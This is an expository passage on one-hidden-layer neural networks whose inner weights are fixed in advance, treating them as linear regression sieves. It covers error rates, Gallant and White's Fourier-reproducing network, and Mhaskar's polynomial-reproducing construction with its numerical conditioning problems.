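# Single-hidden-layer networks with smooth activations as linear expansions in a fixed basis

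## A network as a linear expansion, and the error of fitting one

A neural network with one hidden layer takes d numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_d), as input. It computes K weighted sums of them, each with different weights, adds a constant to each sum, and applies the same fixed function of one variable to each result. Its output is a weighted sum of the K values. Since the late 1980s, statisticians and econometricians have used such networks for regression, that is, to estimate an unknown function from noisy observations of its values.

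Most users fit all the weights to the data. A simpler option is to choose the weights inside the activations beforehand and fit only the ones that multiply the K hidden-unit outputs. The network is then a linear expansion in known functions, like a Fourier series or a polynomial. Statisticians understand the fitting error of linear expansions very well, and the same theory applies to this kind of network, provided that someone can find good functions to use in it.

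### Inner weights and outer weights

Written out, the network is

f(x) = Σ_j c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to K.

Each function σ(w_j·x + b_j) is a unit. All units share the activation function σ, and common smooth choices are the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and tanh. The inner weights are the d numbers in each w_j, which weight the entries of x, and the biases b_j. The c_j are the outer weights.

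Without biases, a one-input network with σ = sin can compute only odd functions, so it cannot approximate cos x near 0. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that networks with biases, enough units and freely chosen weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Their theorem does not give the number of units needed for a given accuracy, which is the number that matters for fitting.

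If we choose all the w_j and b_j before looking at the target function or any data, the units are K known functions of x, and only the c_j remain to be found. We call the result a fixed-basis network. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva, 2026) draws the w_j and b_j at random, as do random feature models and extreme learning machines, but a formula can also be used to set them. The network can be as nonlinear in x as the units allow, but it is linear in the c_j, which is what matters for fitting.

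To fit it, collect n observations (x_i, y_i) and put the value of unit j at input x_i into row i, column j of a matrix G, which has n rows and K columns. The outer weights that minimise the sum of squared errors are

ĉ = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀy,

the textbook solution of a linear regression. (If some columns are redundant, a generalised inverse takes the place of the ordinary one.) An analyst fitting a cubic does the same thing with the columns 1, x, x² and x³. Nothing in the formula depends on where the columns came from.

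Fitting the inner weights as well means finding K(d + 2) numbers instead of K, or 1,200 instead of 100 for a network with 100 units and 10 inputs. The sum of squared errors can then have many local minima. The weights may also have no single right value. In *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) give an example where the true function is a single unit with outer weight α and the analyst fits two units. The two-unit network can reproduce the true function by making both units identical and splitting α between them in any proportion, or by giving one unit an outer weight of zero. No amount of data can distinguish these solutions. Shen and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the function rather than the weights, which makes sense for fixed-basis networks too.

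### Sieves

If the number of units K is held constant, a fixed-basis network can only produce functions of one particular form, and the true function will rarely have that form. K therefore has to grow with the sample size n, but not too fast, because a network with as many units as observations can usually fit every data point exactly, including the noise. In 1981 the mathematician Ulf Grenander proposed fitting over a sequence of function classes, one for each sample size, that get richer as n grows and eventually come close to every function of interest. He called the sequence a sieve. The standard survey of the method is Chen's *Large Sample Sieve Estimation of Semi-Nonparametric Models* (2007).

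The span of a list of functions is the set of all functions obtained by varying the outer weights on them. A sieve is linear if each of its classes is the span of a fixed, finite list. Examples are polynomials of growing degree, Fourier series, and splines, which are pieces of polynomial joined smoothly at chosen points. A sieve is nonlinear if the functions in the list are also fitted, and Chen's main example is the one-hidden-layer network with fitted inner weights. One way to tell the two apart is to add two functions from the same class. The sum of two functions in the span of the same K units is also in that span, but the sum of two K-unit networks with different inner weights generally takes 2K units. The same formula can therefore belong to a linear or a nonlinear sieve, depending on whether the inner weights were fixed before the data were seen.

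### The error of least squares

The error of fitting a linear sieve has an exact formula. Suppose that y_i = f0(x_i) + e_i, where f0 is the unknown function, the inputs x_i are fixed numbers, and the errors e_i are uncorrelated with mean zero and the same variance v. Let F be the list of true values f0(x_1), …, f0(x_n), and let y and e be the lists of observations and errors.

As the outer weights vary, the list of n network values Gc traces out a flat subspace of n-dimensional space. Its dimension is K if no unit is redundant at the observed inputs, and less otherwise. Least squares picks the point of this subspace nearest to y, which is the orthogonal projection Py. Since y = F + e, the error of the fit is

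Py − F = Pe − (F − PF).

The piece Pe lies inside the subspace and the piece F − PF is perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add:

‖Py − F‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖F − PF‖².

The last term contains no noise. It is the squared distance from the truth to the nearest function in the span. The other term is pure noise, and its expected value is v times the trace of P, which equals v times the dimension of the subspace. Intuitively, noise of equal variance puts the same expected squared length v into each of n perpendicular directions, and the projection keeps K of them. Dividing by n gives

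expected squared error = vK/n + A²,

where the squared error is an average over the n inputs, and A² is the average squared gap between f0 and the best function in the span. The term vK/n is the estimation error and A is the approximation error.

This is an equality for every n, and its derivation assumes neither normal noise nor any smoothness of f0. The units matter only through their span, which determines the projection P, so any other K functions with the same span give the same fit and the same error.

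Suppose a network has one input and two units, tanh(x) and tanh(1.001x), which are almost the same function. Their span also contains the difference [tanh(1.001x) − tanh(x)]/0.001, which is very nearly x(1 − tanh²x), an ordinary function with a hump on each side of zero. Regressing on tanh(x) and this difference gives two moderate outer weights. Regressing on the two original units gives the second unit a weight 1,000 times as large as the weight on the difference, with a standard error also 1,000 times as large, and gives the first unit a nearly opposite weight that cancels most of it. The two fitted functions are identical, and the estimation error is 2v/n for both.

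Units are ill-conditioned when they are so nearly redundant that tiny changes in the data or in rounding move the outer weights a lot. Ill-conditioning does not enter the formula for the squared error of an exactly computed fit. It does affect fits computed with a limited number of digits, and it makes inference, such as the construction of confidence intervals, harder.

### Inputs that are random

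The formula measures the error at the inputs already observed, but a user normally wants predictions at new ones. If the inputs are random draws from some distribution, plain least squares can predict very badly at a new input far from anything in the sample, where small errors in the outer weights produce huge predictions.

The usual remedy is truncation. Fit by least squares, then cut every prediction off at m and −m, where m² is an upper limit on the mean of y² at any given input. Györfi, Kohler and colleagues, in *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression*, bounded the error of this procedure without any assumption on how the inputs are distributed. If A² now stands for the mean squared gap at a fresh random input, their bound amounts to

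expected squared error ≤ C m² K (log n + 1)/n + 8A²,

with C a constant that depends on nothing in the problem. For a million observations the factor log n + 1 is about 15.

The logarithm and the factor of 8 on A² are both unnecessary. Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Distribution-Free Robust Linear Regression*, showed that the same truncated estimator has expected squared error at most 8m²K/(n + 1) + A². They state the bound for functions that are linear in the inputs, and it also applies to a fixed-basis network if the K unit values are treated as the inputs. Compared with the fixed-input formula, this bound has an extra constant factor and replaces the noise variance v with m², which is larger. They also show that this replacement is unavoidable in general, even when the data contain no noise.

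They also show that the bound, which holds on average over samples, can fail on individual samples. In their example, nearly all observations have input 1 and response m, but with probability 1/n an observation has input √n and response 0. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of about m/2. If the rare observation appears four or more times, which happens in roughly one large sample in fifty, the fitted slope is m/5 or below. The squared error then exceeds that of the best line by at least m²/10, however large n is.

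I think this shouldn't worry someone fitting a network much if the units can approximate the true function well, because the example depends on a large approximation error. No line through the origin comes near the true function there, and A² is about m²/2. The squared distance from the fit to f0 is never negative, so by Markov's inequality, when both terms of the bound are small, the error can be large in only a small share of samples.

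### How small the approximation error can be

The rest of the analysis depends on A, which in turn depends on how smooth the target is. A function has Sobolev smoothness s if the squares of its partial derivatives up to order s have finite integrals. Chen works with the closely related Hölder classes, whose derivatives must be bounded everywhere. The exponents below are the same for both.

The classical way to approximate such a function on a d-dimensional cube is to take J functions of each single input, say polynomials or splines, and multiply them in every combination, which gives K = J^d products. The error shrinks like J^(−s), or equivalently K^(−s/d). According to Chen, this rate holds for polynomials without further conditions, for splines with pieces of degree at least s − 1, and for Fourier series if the target continues periodically beyond the cube.

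The worst-case error of a K-dimensional linear space on a class of functions is its error on the function in the class that it approximates worst. The Kolmogorov width of the class is the smallest worst-case error over all K-dimensional spaces. For functions with s derivatives bounded on average, the width is K^(−s/d) up to a constant. The products of polynomials already achieve this rate, so no other fixed list of K functions can do better by more than a constant factor.

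To see why, divide the cube into 2K small cubes, each with a side of about K^(−1/d), and put a smooth bump in each. A bump of width h whose derivatives of order s stay below 1 can have a height of about h^s, which here is K^(−s/d). The combinations of these bumps form a 2K-dimensional space, so for any K-dimensional space of approximations, some combination of size about K^(−s/d) is perpendicular to the whole space. The best approximation to that combination is zero, so the error is also about K^(−s/d).

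### Choosing the number of units

Put A = K^(−s/d) into the error formula and, for the moment, set the noise variance and all other constants to 1:

expected squared error = K/n + K^(−2s/d).

More units raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest, up to a constant factor, where the two are equal, which happens at

K = n^(d/(2s+d)), where each term equals n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that this rate is optimal for functions with s derivatives and d inputs. His theorem concerns the error rather than its square, so the exponent there is half as large. No estimator can achieve a faster rate uniformly over the whole class. This limit also applies to networks with fitted inner weights, which the Kolmogorov width does not cover because their functions do not form a linear space. Fitting the inner weights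 can therefore improve the rate only if the targets have some structure beyond s derivatives.

Linear sieves reach Stone's rate. Chen, Racine and Swanson (2001), in *Semiparametric ARX Neural Network Models with an Application to Forecasting Inflation*, report it for Fourier series, polynomials, splines and wavelets, even when observations depend on one another over time. For independent observations and least squares without truncation, Chen's survey gives the error as √(K/n) + A in order of magnitude, the square root of the formula above, provided that the density of the inputs is bounded away from zero and infinity and K does not grow too fast. K²/n must go to zero for splines, and K³/n for polynomials. With K = n^(d/(2s+d)), these limits on K become s > d/2 for splines and s > d for polynomials. They depend on how high a function in the span can peak relative to its average size. Polynomials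 can peak sharply near the edges of the cube, so their condition is stricter.

Some numbers make the role of d plain. Take a million observations and s = 2, still with all constants set to 1.

With d = 2 inputs, the best K is about 1,000,000^(2/6) = 100. Each of the two error terms is then 0.0001, so a typical prediction is off by somewhat more than 0.01. With 10 units the approximation term rises to 0.01, and with 10,000 units the estimation term rises to 0.01, each a hundred times its value at K = 100.

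With d = 10 inputs, K is about 1,000,000^(10/14), or roughly 19,000, and each error term is about 0.02, so a typical prediction is off by about 0.2. The matrix G has about 19 billion entries and takes up about 150 gigabytes in double precision. Reducing each error term to 0.0001, as in the two-input case, would require 10^14 observations and ten billion units.

| | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Units K | 100 | about 19,000 |
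| Each error term | 0.0001 | about 0.02 |
| Functions per input, J = K^(1/d) | 10 | about 2.7 |
| Observations needed for terms of 0.0001 | 10^6 | 10^14 |

In the third row, nineteen thousand products spread over ten inputs leave fewer than three functions for each input. This is the curse of dimensionality, and by Stone's theorem no method can avoid it for the class as a whole. The exponent in the rate depends only on the ratio s/d, so smoothness can compensate for a larger number of inputs. A function of ten inputs with ten derivatives has the same rate as a function of two inputs with two, although the constants, set to 1 here, may be far worse.

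The second example also does not meet Chen's conditions, because s = 2 is less than d/2 = 5. The fixed-input formula and the bound of Mourtada and colleagues still apply to it.

All of this holds for any fixed list of functions that achieves the rate K^(−s/d). Products of polynomials or splines achieve it, which is a classical result. A network unit σ(w·x + b) varies only along the direction w, so it is neither a product of one-variable functions nor confined to a small cube. A fixed-basis network requires choosing K directions and biases before seeing the target, so that the span of the units is about as good as the best linear space of the same dimension. The remaining questions are which fixed units achieve K^(−s/d), how large their weights must be, how they affect conditioning, and what they require of σ.

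## Gallant and White's network that reproduces a Fourier series

A Fourier series writes a function as a sum of sines and cosines with whole-number frequencies. For smooth targets with period 2π, these series reach the best possible rate, K^(−s/d). A fixed-basis network whose units add up to sines and cosines could therefore match any linear sieve on those targets, up to a constant. Gallant and White (1988) found such units in *There Exists a Neural Network That Does Not Make Avoidable Mistakes*. They fixed ("hardwired") the inner weights by a formula and proved that the output can equal any finite Fourier series. With enough units, the network can approximate any square-integrable function as closely as desired. The title means that the form of the network does not force any error on the user.

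Earlier proofs of this kind needed two hidden layers, or one layer with infinitely many units, according to Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989, *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*).

The result would be trivial if the activation function could be the cosine, because cos(kt) would then be a single unit. *A Novel Fourier Feature Network for Solving Partial Differential Equations* (2026) proposes such a network. In 1988, however, researchers expected a squashing function, which never decreases and goes from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, so Gallant and White had to build the oscillating cosine from such functions.

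### Two units make one wave

Their activation function, the cosine squasher, is

- ψ(u) = 0 for u below −π/2,
- ψ(u) = (1 + sin u)/2 for u between −π/2 and π/2,
- ψ(u) = 1 for u above π/2.

It is the rising half of a sine wave, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 and continued flat on both sides. (Gallant and White wrote the middle piece with cos(u + 3π/2), which equals sin u.)

A full cosine wave falls from 1 to −1 and then rises back to 1. One unit with a negative outer weight can supply the fall, and a second unit, shifted to the right by π, can supply the rise. For t between 0 and 2π,

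cos t = 1 − 2ψ(t − π/2) + 2ψ(t − 3π/2).

| Range of t | ψ(t − π/2) | ψ(t − 3π/2) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to π | (1 − cos t)/2 | 0 | 1 − (1 − cos t) = cos t |
| π to 2π | 1 | (1 + cos t)/2 | 1 − 2 + (1 + cos t) = cos t |

In the first row, t − π/2 lies in the middle range of ψ, where sin(t − π/2) = −cos t, and the second unit is still 0. In the second row, the first unit has reached 1, and t − 3π/2 lies in the middle range, where sin(t − 3π/2) = cos t. Both units are 0 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right of 2π, and the sum is 1 in both regions. The sum therefore traces one cosine wave between 0 and 2π and equals 1 everywhere else.

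This flatness makes higher frequencies easy. As t goes from 0 to 2π, kt goes from 0 to 2πk and the cosine completes k waves. Each wave needs its own pair of units, and a pair adds nothing before its wave begins or after it ends. So

cos(kt) = 1 + 2 Σ_j (−1)^(j+1) ψ(kt − π/2 − jπ), with j running from 0 to 2k − 1.

All 2k units have inner weight k and differ only in their biases. A sine needs one more unit, because it starts halfway up a rise and so has 2k + 1 rising or falling stretches on the interval. A unit with inner weight 0 and bias π/2 gives the constant 1.

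With d inputs, the terms of the series are cosines and sines of k·x, where k is now a list of d integers. Over the cube [0, 2π]^d, k·x passes through |k_1| + … + |k_d| full periods, and each period again requires two units.

### 110 units with 10 free coefficients

The network needs 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 units to reproduce cosines with frequencies 1 to 10. A Fourier series has only one coefficient for each cosine, so 10 coefficients determine all 110 outer weights. If the coefficient of cos(kt) is a, the 2k units of frequency k must have outer weights −2a, 2a, −2a and so on.

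*Fourier Learning Machines* (Rubel, Meyers and Nicolosi, 2025) describes Gallant and White's own arrangement, which uses more units. Each frequency gets a "clump" of 2(2M + 1) units, where M has to be large enough for the clump to cover every value that k·x + b can take. Half the units in a clump decrease as k·x + b increases, so all of them can have the same outer weight. With one input between 0 and 2π, M = k − 1 is enough. The clump then has 4k − 2 units, and the ten cosines take 200 units in total. The extra units cover negative values, which kt never takes but k·x can take when some entries of k are negative.

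The estimation error depends heavily on whether the analyst enforces the shared weights. If they are enforced, the columns of G for each frequency combine into a single cosine column, and least squares on the network is the same computation as a Fourier regression. With the constant included, the estimation error is 11v/n. If all outer weights are free, the error is 111v/n, about ten times as large, because the 111 units span a space of dimension 111. On any short stretch of the interval, exactly one unit of each frequency is changing, and it follows a cosine of that frequency. Cosines of different frequencies are linearly independent on any interval, so no unit is redundant. The larger span may approximate some targets better, but the Fourier theory does not guarantee this.

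Letting the outer weights vary freely also makes the fitted function less smooth. The slope of ψ is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 0 to 1/2 at −π/2 and from −1/2 to 0 at π/2. When the units sum to an exact cosine, the jumps of neighbouring units cancel. If the outer weights differ even slightly from the required pattern, the fitted function has jumps in its second derivative, which matters when estimating curvature.

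### Which Fourier results carry over

Every theorem about approximation by Fourier series or regression on Fourier terms applies to the network with shared weights. For a periodic target with one input and two derivatives, the best top frequency with n observations is about n^(1/5), with all constants set to 1. With a million observations, that is a top frequency of about 16 and 33 free coefficients, which the network spreads over 561 units.

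Most targets are not periodic, and the network also inherits the Fourier series' difficulty with them. Gallant (1989), in *On Asymptotic Normality when the Number of Regressors Increases*, gives the example of a firm's log cost as a function of its log output. A series with period 2π would imply that conditions at the lowest feasible output are the same as at the highest, which he calls "silly". Rescaling the inputs to stay a small distance from both 0 and 2π fixes this. The gap leaves room to extend a smooth function on the shorter interval to a smooth periodic one, which the series then approximates. If the function has s bounded derivatives and the series has top frequency J, the largest error is about J^(−s), up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

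The gap makes the regression ill-conditioned. With inputs spread uniformly over the whole interval, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of average products of the Fourier terms stays away from zero however many terms there are. When Gallant adds x and x² to the series, as an economist would, and keeps the inputs away from the ends, the smallest eigenvalue falls faster than any power of J. As before, this is a problem for confidence intervals rather than for the squared error. Gallant proved that least-squares estimates from such series, such as the fitted value at a point, are approximately normal around their own mean if the number of terms p grows slowly enough. If the smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero, it is enough that p²/n goes to zero. If it falls faster than any power, he requires p to grow more slowly than any power of n. The most accurate fit needs p to grow like n^(1/(2s+1)),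 so his theorem does not cover it.

### Fitting the inner weights as well

Gallant and White suggested that small networks might do better if their hardwired weights were free to vary. Rubel and colleagues object that the network would then no longer be a Fourier series, because the number of units a clump needs depends on its inner weights and cannot be chosen until those weights are known.

In *Fourier Neural Networks*, Zhumekenov, Uteuliyeva and colleagues (2019) fitted all the weights of cosine-squasher networks with 100 to 800 units using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. One target was |x| on [−π, π], with 500,000 noiseless observations. The squared error fell roughly like K^(−0.48), where K is the number of units. The Fourier series of |x| contains only odd frequencies, and its first J cosines take 2J² units, so an 800-unit network of the same form can contain the 20-term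 series. The squared error of the series falls like J^(−3), or K^(−3/2) in terms of units. Going from 100 to 800 units should therefore cut the error by a factor of about 23, but in the experiment the factor was under 3. The networks could represent much better fits than the ones Adam found.

The result on their other synthetic target supports the opposite conclusion, but it is hard to give it any weight. The target equals 1 inside a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and 0 outside, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 2. An input lands in the smaller ball with probability 2^(−100), so practically every observation was 0 and a constant would have fitted the data perfectly.

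### The convergence rate of McCaffrey and Gallant

In *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks* (1994), McCaffrey and Gallant used the embedding to derive a convergence rate for networks fitted to noisy data. They assume that the target has square-integrable partial derivatives of order s. Since their class of networks can contain Fourier series, known bounds for the series also bound the network's approximation error, which is below order K^(−1/2) for smooth targets. They combine this bound with a general theorem on estimation error to get a rate for the unsquared error. As s grows, this rate approaches n^(−1/2), the rate of an ordinary regression with a fixed number of coefficients.

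For finite s their squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d+5)), again up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Stone's optimal rate has the same form without the 5. Part of the gap comes from the number of units. A series with frequencies up to J in each of d inputs has about J^d terms, and each term needs about J units, so the network has about J^(d+1) units. If all their outer weights are free, the squared error is at most of order J^(d+1)/n + J^(−2s), and the best J gives n^(−2s/(2s+d+1)). The number of units therefore explains 1 of the 5, and the other 4 probably reflect the method of proof more than the networks.

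The table shows what the exponents amount to for two inputs and a million observations, with all constants set to 1.

| Squared error | s = 2 | s = 10 | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone's optimal rate | 0.0001 | 0.0000035 | 0.000001 |
| Fixed inner weights, all outer weights free | 0.00037 | 0.0000061 | 0.000001 |
| McCaffrey and Gallant | 0.0066 | 0.000036 | 0.000001 |

At s = 2 the guarantee is 66 times worse than the optimum, and at s = 10 about 10 times worse. Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, credits a 1991 version of this work with showing that sigmoidal units with fixed inner weights are "nearly minimax", meaning that their worst-case error is close to the best any estimator can achieve. That description is fair for very smooth targets but generous for targets with two derivatives.

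### Logistic and tanh units

The construction depends on a specially designed activation function. The identity for cos t works because ψ is exactly a piece of a sine wave on one interval and exactly flat outside it. Neither the logistic function nor tanh has these properties. Hornik and colleagues made the same point in 1989, writing that the theorem covers "only a particular class" of networks.

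They nevertheless used the cosine squasher to handle all other squashing functions. Any squashing function is nearly a step function when its inner weight is large, and a sum of many small steps can approximate the cosine squasher ψ. Sums of any squashing function can therefore approximate ψ, cosine squashers add up to cosines, and sums of cosines can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

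The staircase in Hornik and colleagues' proof, though, needs about 200 steep units to stay within 0.01 of a single cosine squasher. The 110 squashers for frequencies 1 to 10 would become 22,000 logistic units with inner weights in the thousands, and the errors of the separate staircases could still add up. Hornik and colleagues did not try to count units. The rate K^(−s/d) for standard smooth activations came from a different construction, which uses polynomials instead of cosines.

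## Mhaskar's network that reproduces polynomials

Polynomials approximate smooth functions at the same rate as Fourier series, and the target does not have to be periodic. Mhaskar (1996) showed in *Neural Networks for Optimal Approximation of Smooth and Analytic Functions* that a fixed-basis network can approximate every polynomial up to a given degree as closely as desired, with about one unit per coefficient. The activation can be the logistic function, tanh or almost any other smooth function, whereas Gallant and White needed one designed for the purpose.

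Mhaskar and Micchelli had already come close to the optimal number of units in *How to Choose an Activation Function*, using a Fourier approach. They combined shifted logistic units into a function that decays to zero on both sides, then summed copies of it spaced 2π apart to get a periodic function. Their network needed about N^(d/s)(log N)² units to reach an error of 1/N, while the optimal number is about N^(d/s). Using polynomials instead removes the (log N)² factor.

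### Powers of x as derivatives

Take a network with one input and look at the unit σ(wx + b) as a function of its inner weight w, holding x fixed. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to w is xσ′(wx + b). Every further differentiation brings out another factor x, so the k-th derivative is x^k σ^(k)(wx + b), where σ^(k) is the k-th derivative of σ. At w = 0 the argument of σ^(k) equals b for every x, and the k-th derivative becomes

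x^k σ^(k)(b),

which is a constant times x^k.

A network can approximate a derivative by a finite difference. For k = 1, [σ(b + hx) − σ(b)]/h uses two units with outer weights 1/h and −1/h, and it tends to xσ′(b) as the step h tends to 0. A k-th difference needs k + 1 units with equally spaced inner weights. Dividing it by h^k σ^(k)(b) gives x^k, up to an error that tends to 0 as h does.

The division fails if σ^(k)(b) = 0, so b must be chosen to avoid this. For the logistic function, b = 0 fails for every even k ≥ 2, because σ − 1/2 is odd and its even derivatives are zero there. The bias b = 1 works for every k. Each derivative of σ is a nonzero polynomial in σ with integer coefficients, and σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is transcendental, so it cannot be a root of any of these polynomials.

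Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, states that if σ has derivatives of all orders on some interval and is not a polynomial there, the interval contains a point b at which no derivative of σ is zero. The behavior of σ outside the interval doesn't matter, because a small enough h keeps the argument of every unit inside it. The condition excludes the ReLU function max(0, u), which consists of two straight lines, and polynomials, whose derivatives are all zero beyond some order.

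### Three logistic units that compute x²

With the logistic function, b = 1 and h = 0.1, the second difference is

x² ≈ [σ(1 + 0.1x) − 2σ(1) + σ(1 − 0.1x)] / (0.01 σ″(1)).

Here σ″(1) is −0.09086, so the outer weights are about −1,101, 2,201 and −1,101. By Taylor's theorem, the network's output is x² − 0.0011x⁴ plus much smaller terms, so the error on [−1, 1] is at most about 0.0011. At x = 1, the three weighted units contribute −825.75, 1,609.24 and −782.49, which add up to 0.9989 before rounding.

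The three terms nearly cancel, leaving a sum several hundred times smaller than any one of them. Errors in the units' values do not cancel in the same way. If each unit is off by at most δ, the output can be off by (1,101 + 2,201 + 1,101)δ, or about 4,400δ. For example, if a computer rounds the units' values to four decimals, the bracket is a whole multiple of 0.0001, so the network can only produce multiples of 0.11. At x = 1 it returns 1.10.

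A smaller step doesn't necessarily reduce the error. The error of the finite difference is about 0.11h², and the error from rounding is up to 44δ/h². In single precision, where δ is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for numbers near 0.7, the sum of the two is smallest, about 0.0008, at a step of about 0.06. In double precision the best step is about 0.0004 and the error about 3 × 10⁻⁸, even if only the unit values are rounded.

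The problem is much worse for higher powers, because the outer weights for x^k are the binomial coefficients, with alternating signs, divided by h^k σ^(k)(b), so they grow like h^(−k). For x^10 with b = 1 and h = 0.1, their absolute values add up to about 2.9 trillion. Rounding in double precision can then change the output by only about 0.00016, but the finite difference itself is off by about 0.15 at x = 1. A step of 0.01 reduces that error to about 0.0016 but multiplies the outer weights by 10^10, so the rounding error can exceed a million.

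*On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) gives a general bound on the weights for tanh. The error of a central difference shrinks like h², so an accuracy of ε requires h to be of order √ε, and the weights for x^k grow like ε^(−k/2), times a factor that increases very fast with k. The paper also uses the symmetry of tanh to save units. With b = 0, the units for −h and h are negatives of each other, so half of them are redundant. A network of (k + 1)/2 units can then approximate all the odd powers up to x^k, because the lower powers reuse the units of the highest.

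### Products of several inputs

Every unit is constant in all directions perpendicular to its inner weights, and it may seem odd that sums of such functions can produce a product like x₁x₂. The smallest case shows how. Since (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂, two squares along the diagonals are enough, and the finite difference that does it takes four units:

x₁x₂ ≈ [σ(b + h(x₁ + x₂)) − σ(b + h(x₁ − x₂)) − σ(b + h(−x₁ + x₂)) + σ(b − h(x₁ + x₂))] / (4h²σ″(b)).

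Similarly, a product of r inputs takes 2^r units, one for each choice of signs. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) derives this for activations with only r + 1 continuous derivatives and tracks how large the weights become.

For general polynomials Mhaskar uses a grid. The units are

σ(b + h j·x), with j running over all lists of d whole numbers between −m and m,

so there are K = (2m + 1)^d of them, all with the same bias. Differentiating σ(b + w·x) at w = 0, α₁ times in w₁, α₂ times in w₂ and so on, gives x₁^α₁ ⋯ x_d^α_d times a derivative of σ at b. In each direction the grid has 2m + 1 points, enough for differences up to order 2m. The network can therefore approximate every product of powers in which no exponent exceeds 2m. There are exactly (2m + 1)^d such products, as many as there are units.

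As h shrinks, the span of the units approaches the space of polynomials of degree at most 2m in each input, which has the same dimension. By the projection argument for least squares, the fitted function depends only on the span. So when h is small, fitting the outer weights of this network is almost the same as polynomial regression in exact arithmetic, as long as the observed inputs can determine the polynomial.

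### From polynomials to the rate K^(−s/d)

Let f have s bounded derivatives on the cube [−1, 1]^d. Substituting x_i = cos θ_i turns f into a function of the angles θ_i that is periodic in each of them, whether or not f was periodic. Its Fourier series contains only products of cosines, and cos(kθ) is a polynomial of degree k in cos θ, called a Chebyshev polynomial. A Fourier approximation in the angles is thus a polynomial approximation in x. The classical theory provides a polynomial P with degree at most 2m in each input and

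|f(x) − P(x)| ≤ C m^(−s) for all x in the cube,

where C depends on d, s and the size of the derivatives of f. The coefficients of P depend linearly on f.

For fixed m, there are finitely many Chebyshev polynomials to reproduce, and their coefficients are uniformly bounded over all targets whose derivatives are bounded by 1. A single small enough h therefore brings the network within m^(−s) of P for every such target. Since K = (2m + 1)^d is at most (3m)^d, the total error is at most a constant times K^(−s/d), which is the rate of the Kolmogorov width.

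With the number of units chosen as before, least squares on Mhaskar's units therefore achieves Stone's optimal rate in exact arithmetic. The rate guaranteed for Gallant and White's network with all outer weights free is slower.

The grid needs many units when there are many inputs. With d = 10, even m = 1 takes 3^10 = 59,049 units, while the best number for a million observations and two derivatives was about 19,000. The grid is this large because it includes products such as x₁²x₂² ⋯ x₁₀², which have degree 2 in each input and degree 20 in total. The rate does not require these products, and Pinkus leaves them out in his version of the proof. He writes every polynomial of total degree k as a sum of one-variable polynomials along a fixed set of directions, and builds each of these from k + 1 units. For ten inputs and k = 5, this takes 2,002 directions and 12,012 units. According to *Why and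 When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), it is enough to have as many units as the polynomial has coefficients, which here is 3,003.

No finite s captures the smoothness of an analytic function, which equals its Taylor series around each point. If such a function f also extends to complex inputs near the cube, the error of polynomial approximation shrinks geometrically with the degree, and the network's error falls like ρ^(−cK^(1/d)) for some ρ > 1 and c > 0. For 1/(1 + x²) on [−1, 1], a polynomial of degree 20 has an error below 10⁻⁸, and 21 units can approximate that polynomial closely in exact arithmetic. Geuchen and Voigtlaender (2023), in *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks*, prove an explicit version of this rate, with c = 1/17, for networks with complex weights. The exponent 1/d still limits the gain in high dimensions, because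 with ten inputs even 19,000 units give K^(1/d) = 2.7.

### Whether the inner weights depend on the target

Two papers from August 2026 give opposite descriptions of the hidden parameters in Mhaskar's construction. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks*, say these parameters are "optimized as part of the approximation". Li, Mao and Xu (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks*, write out the units σ(b + h j·x) and describe the parameters as prescribed independently of the target.

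Li and colleagues are right, because the target f does not appear in b, h or j, and the same h works for the whole class. The target affects the network only through the coefficients of P, which are linear in f, and the outer weights are linear in those coefficients. Mhaskar's 1996 final report on the project, *Neural Networks for Localized Function Approximation*, makes the same point about all the networks built for Sobolev classes: "None of them use any nonlinear optimization." They are linear operators given by explicit formulas. Geuchen and Voigtlaender, in their generalisation, also fix the hidden layer first and then show that the outer weights are a continuous linear function of the target.

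This confusion affects which results are considered new. Fu and Wang say it is unresolved how well networks with prescribed parameters and standard smooth activations can approximate functions. Mhaskar had resolved this for prescribed parameters thirty years earlier, if the error is measured in the function values. The newer results concern units drawn at random, and prescribed units spread out enough that the outer weights grow only polynomially.

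### Pinkus's doubt

Pinkus recognized in 1999 that the theorem describes a linear method. He remarks that all the biases can equal the same b, that the inner weights can be chosen independently of the target, and that the target then enters only linearly, through the polynomial. He adds that if networks with K units approximate no better than polynomials with K coefficients, "one cannot but wonder if it is really worthwhile using this model".

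For Mhaskar's own network the doubt seems justified. Polynomial regression would give almost the same fit in exact arithmetic and a better fit on a real computer, since Chebyshev polynomials don't require outer weights in the trillions. Pinkus warns against reading the theorems as advice. He proves that inner weights from any sequence shrinking to zero, with biases from any small interval where σ is smooth and not a polynomial, are enough to approximate every continuous function, but adds that using only such a minimal set "would be wrong".

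The doubt applies less to networks with fitted inner weights, which might do better than polynomials on the same targets. Stone's theorem rules out a better rate in noisy regression, but not a better approximation with the same number of units.

### Lower bounds when the inner weights are fitted

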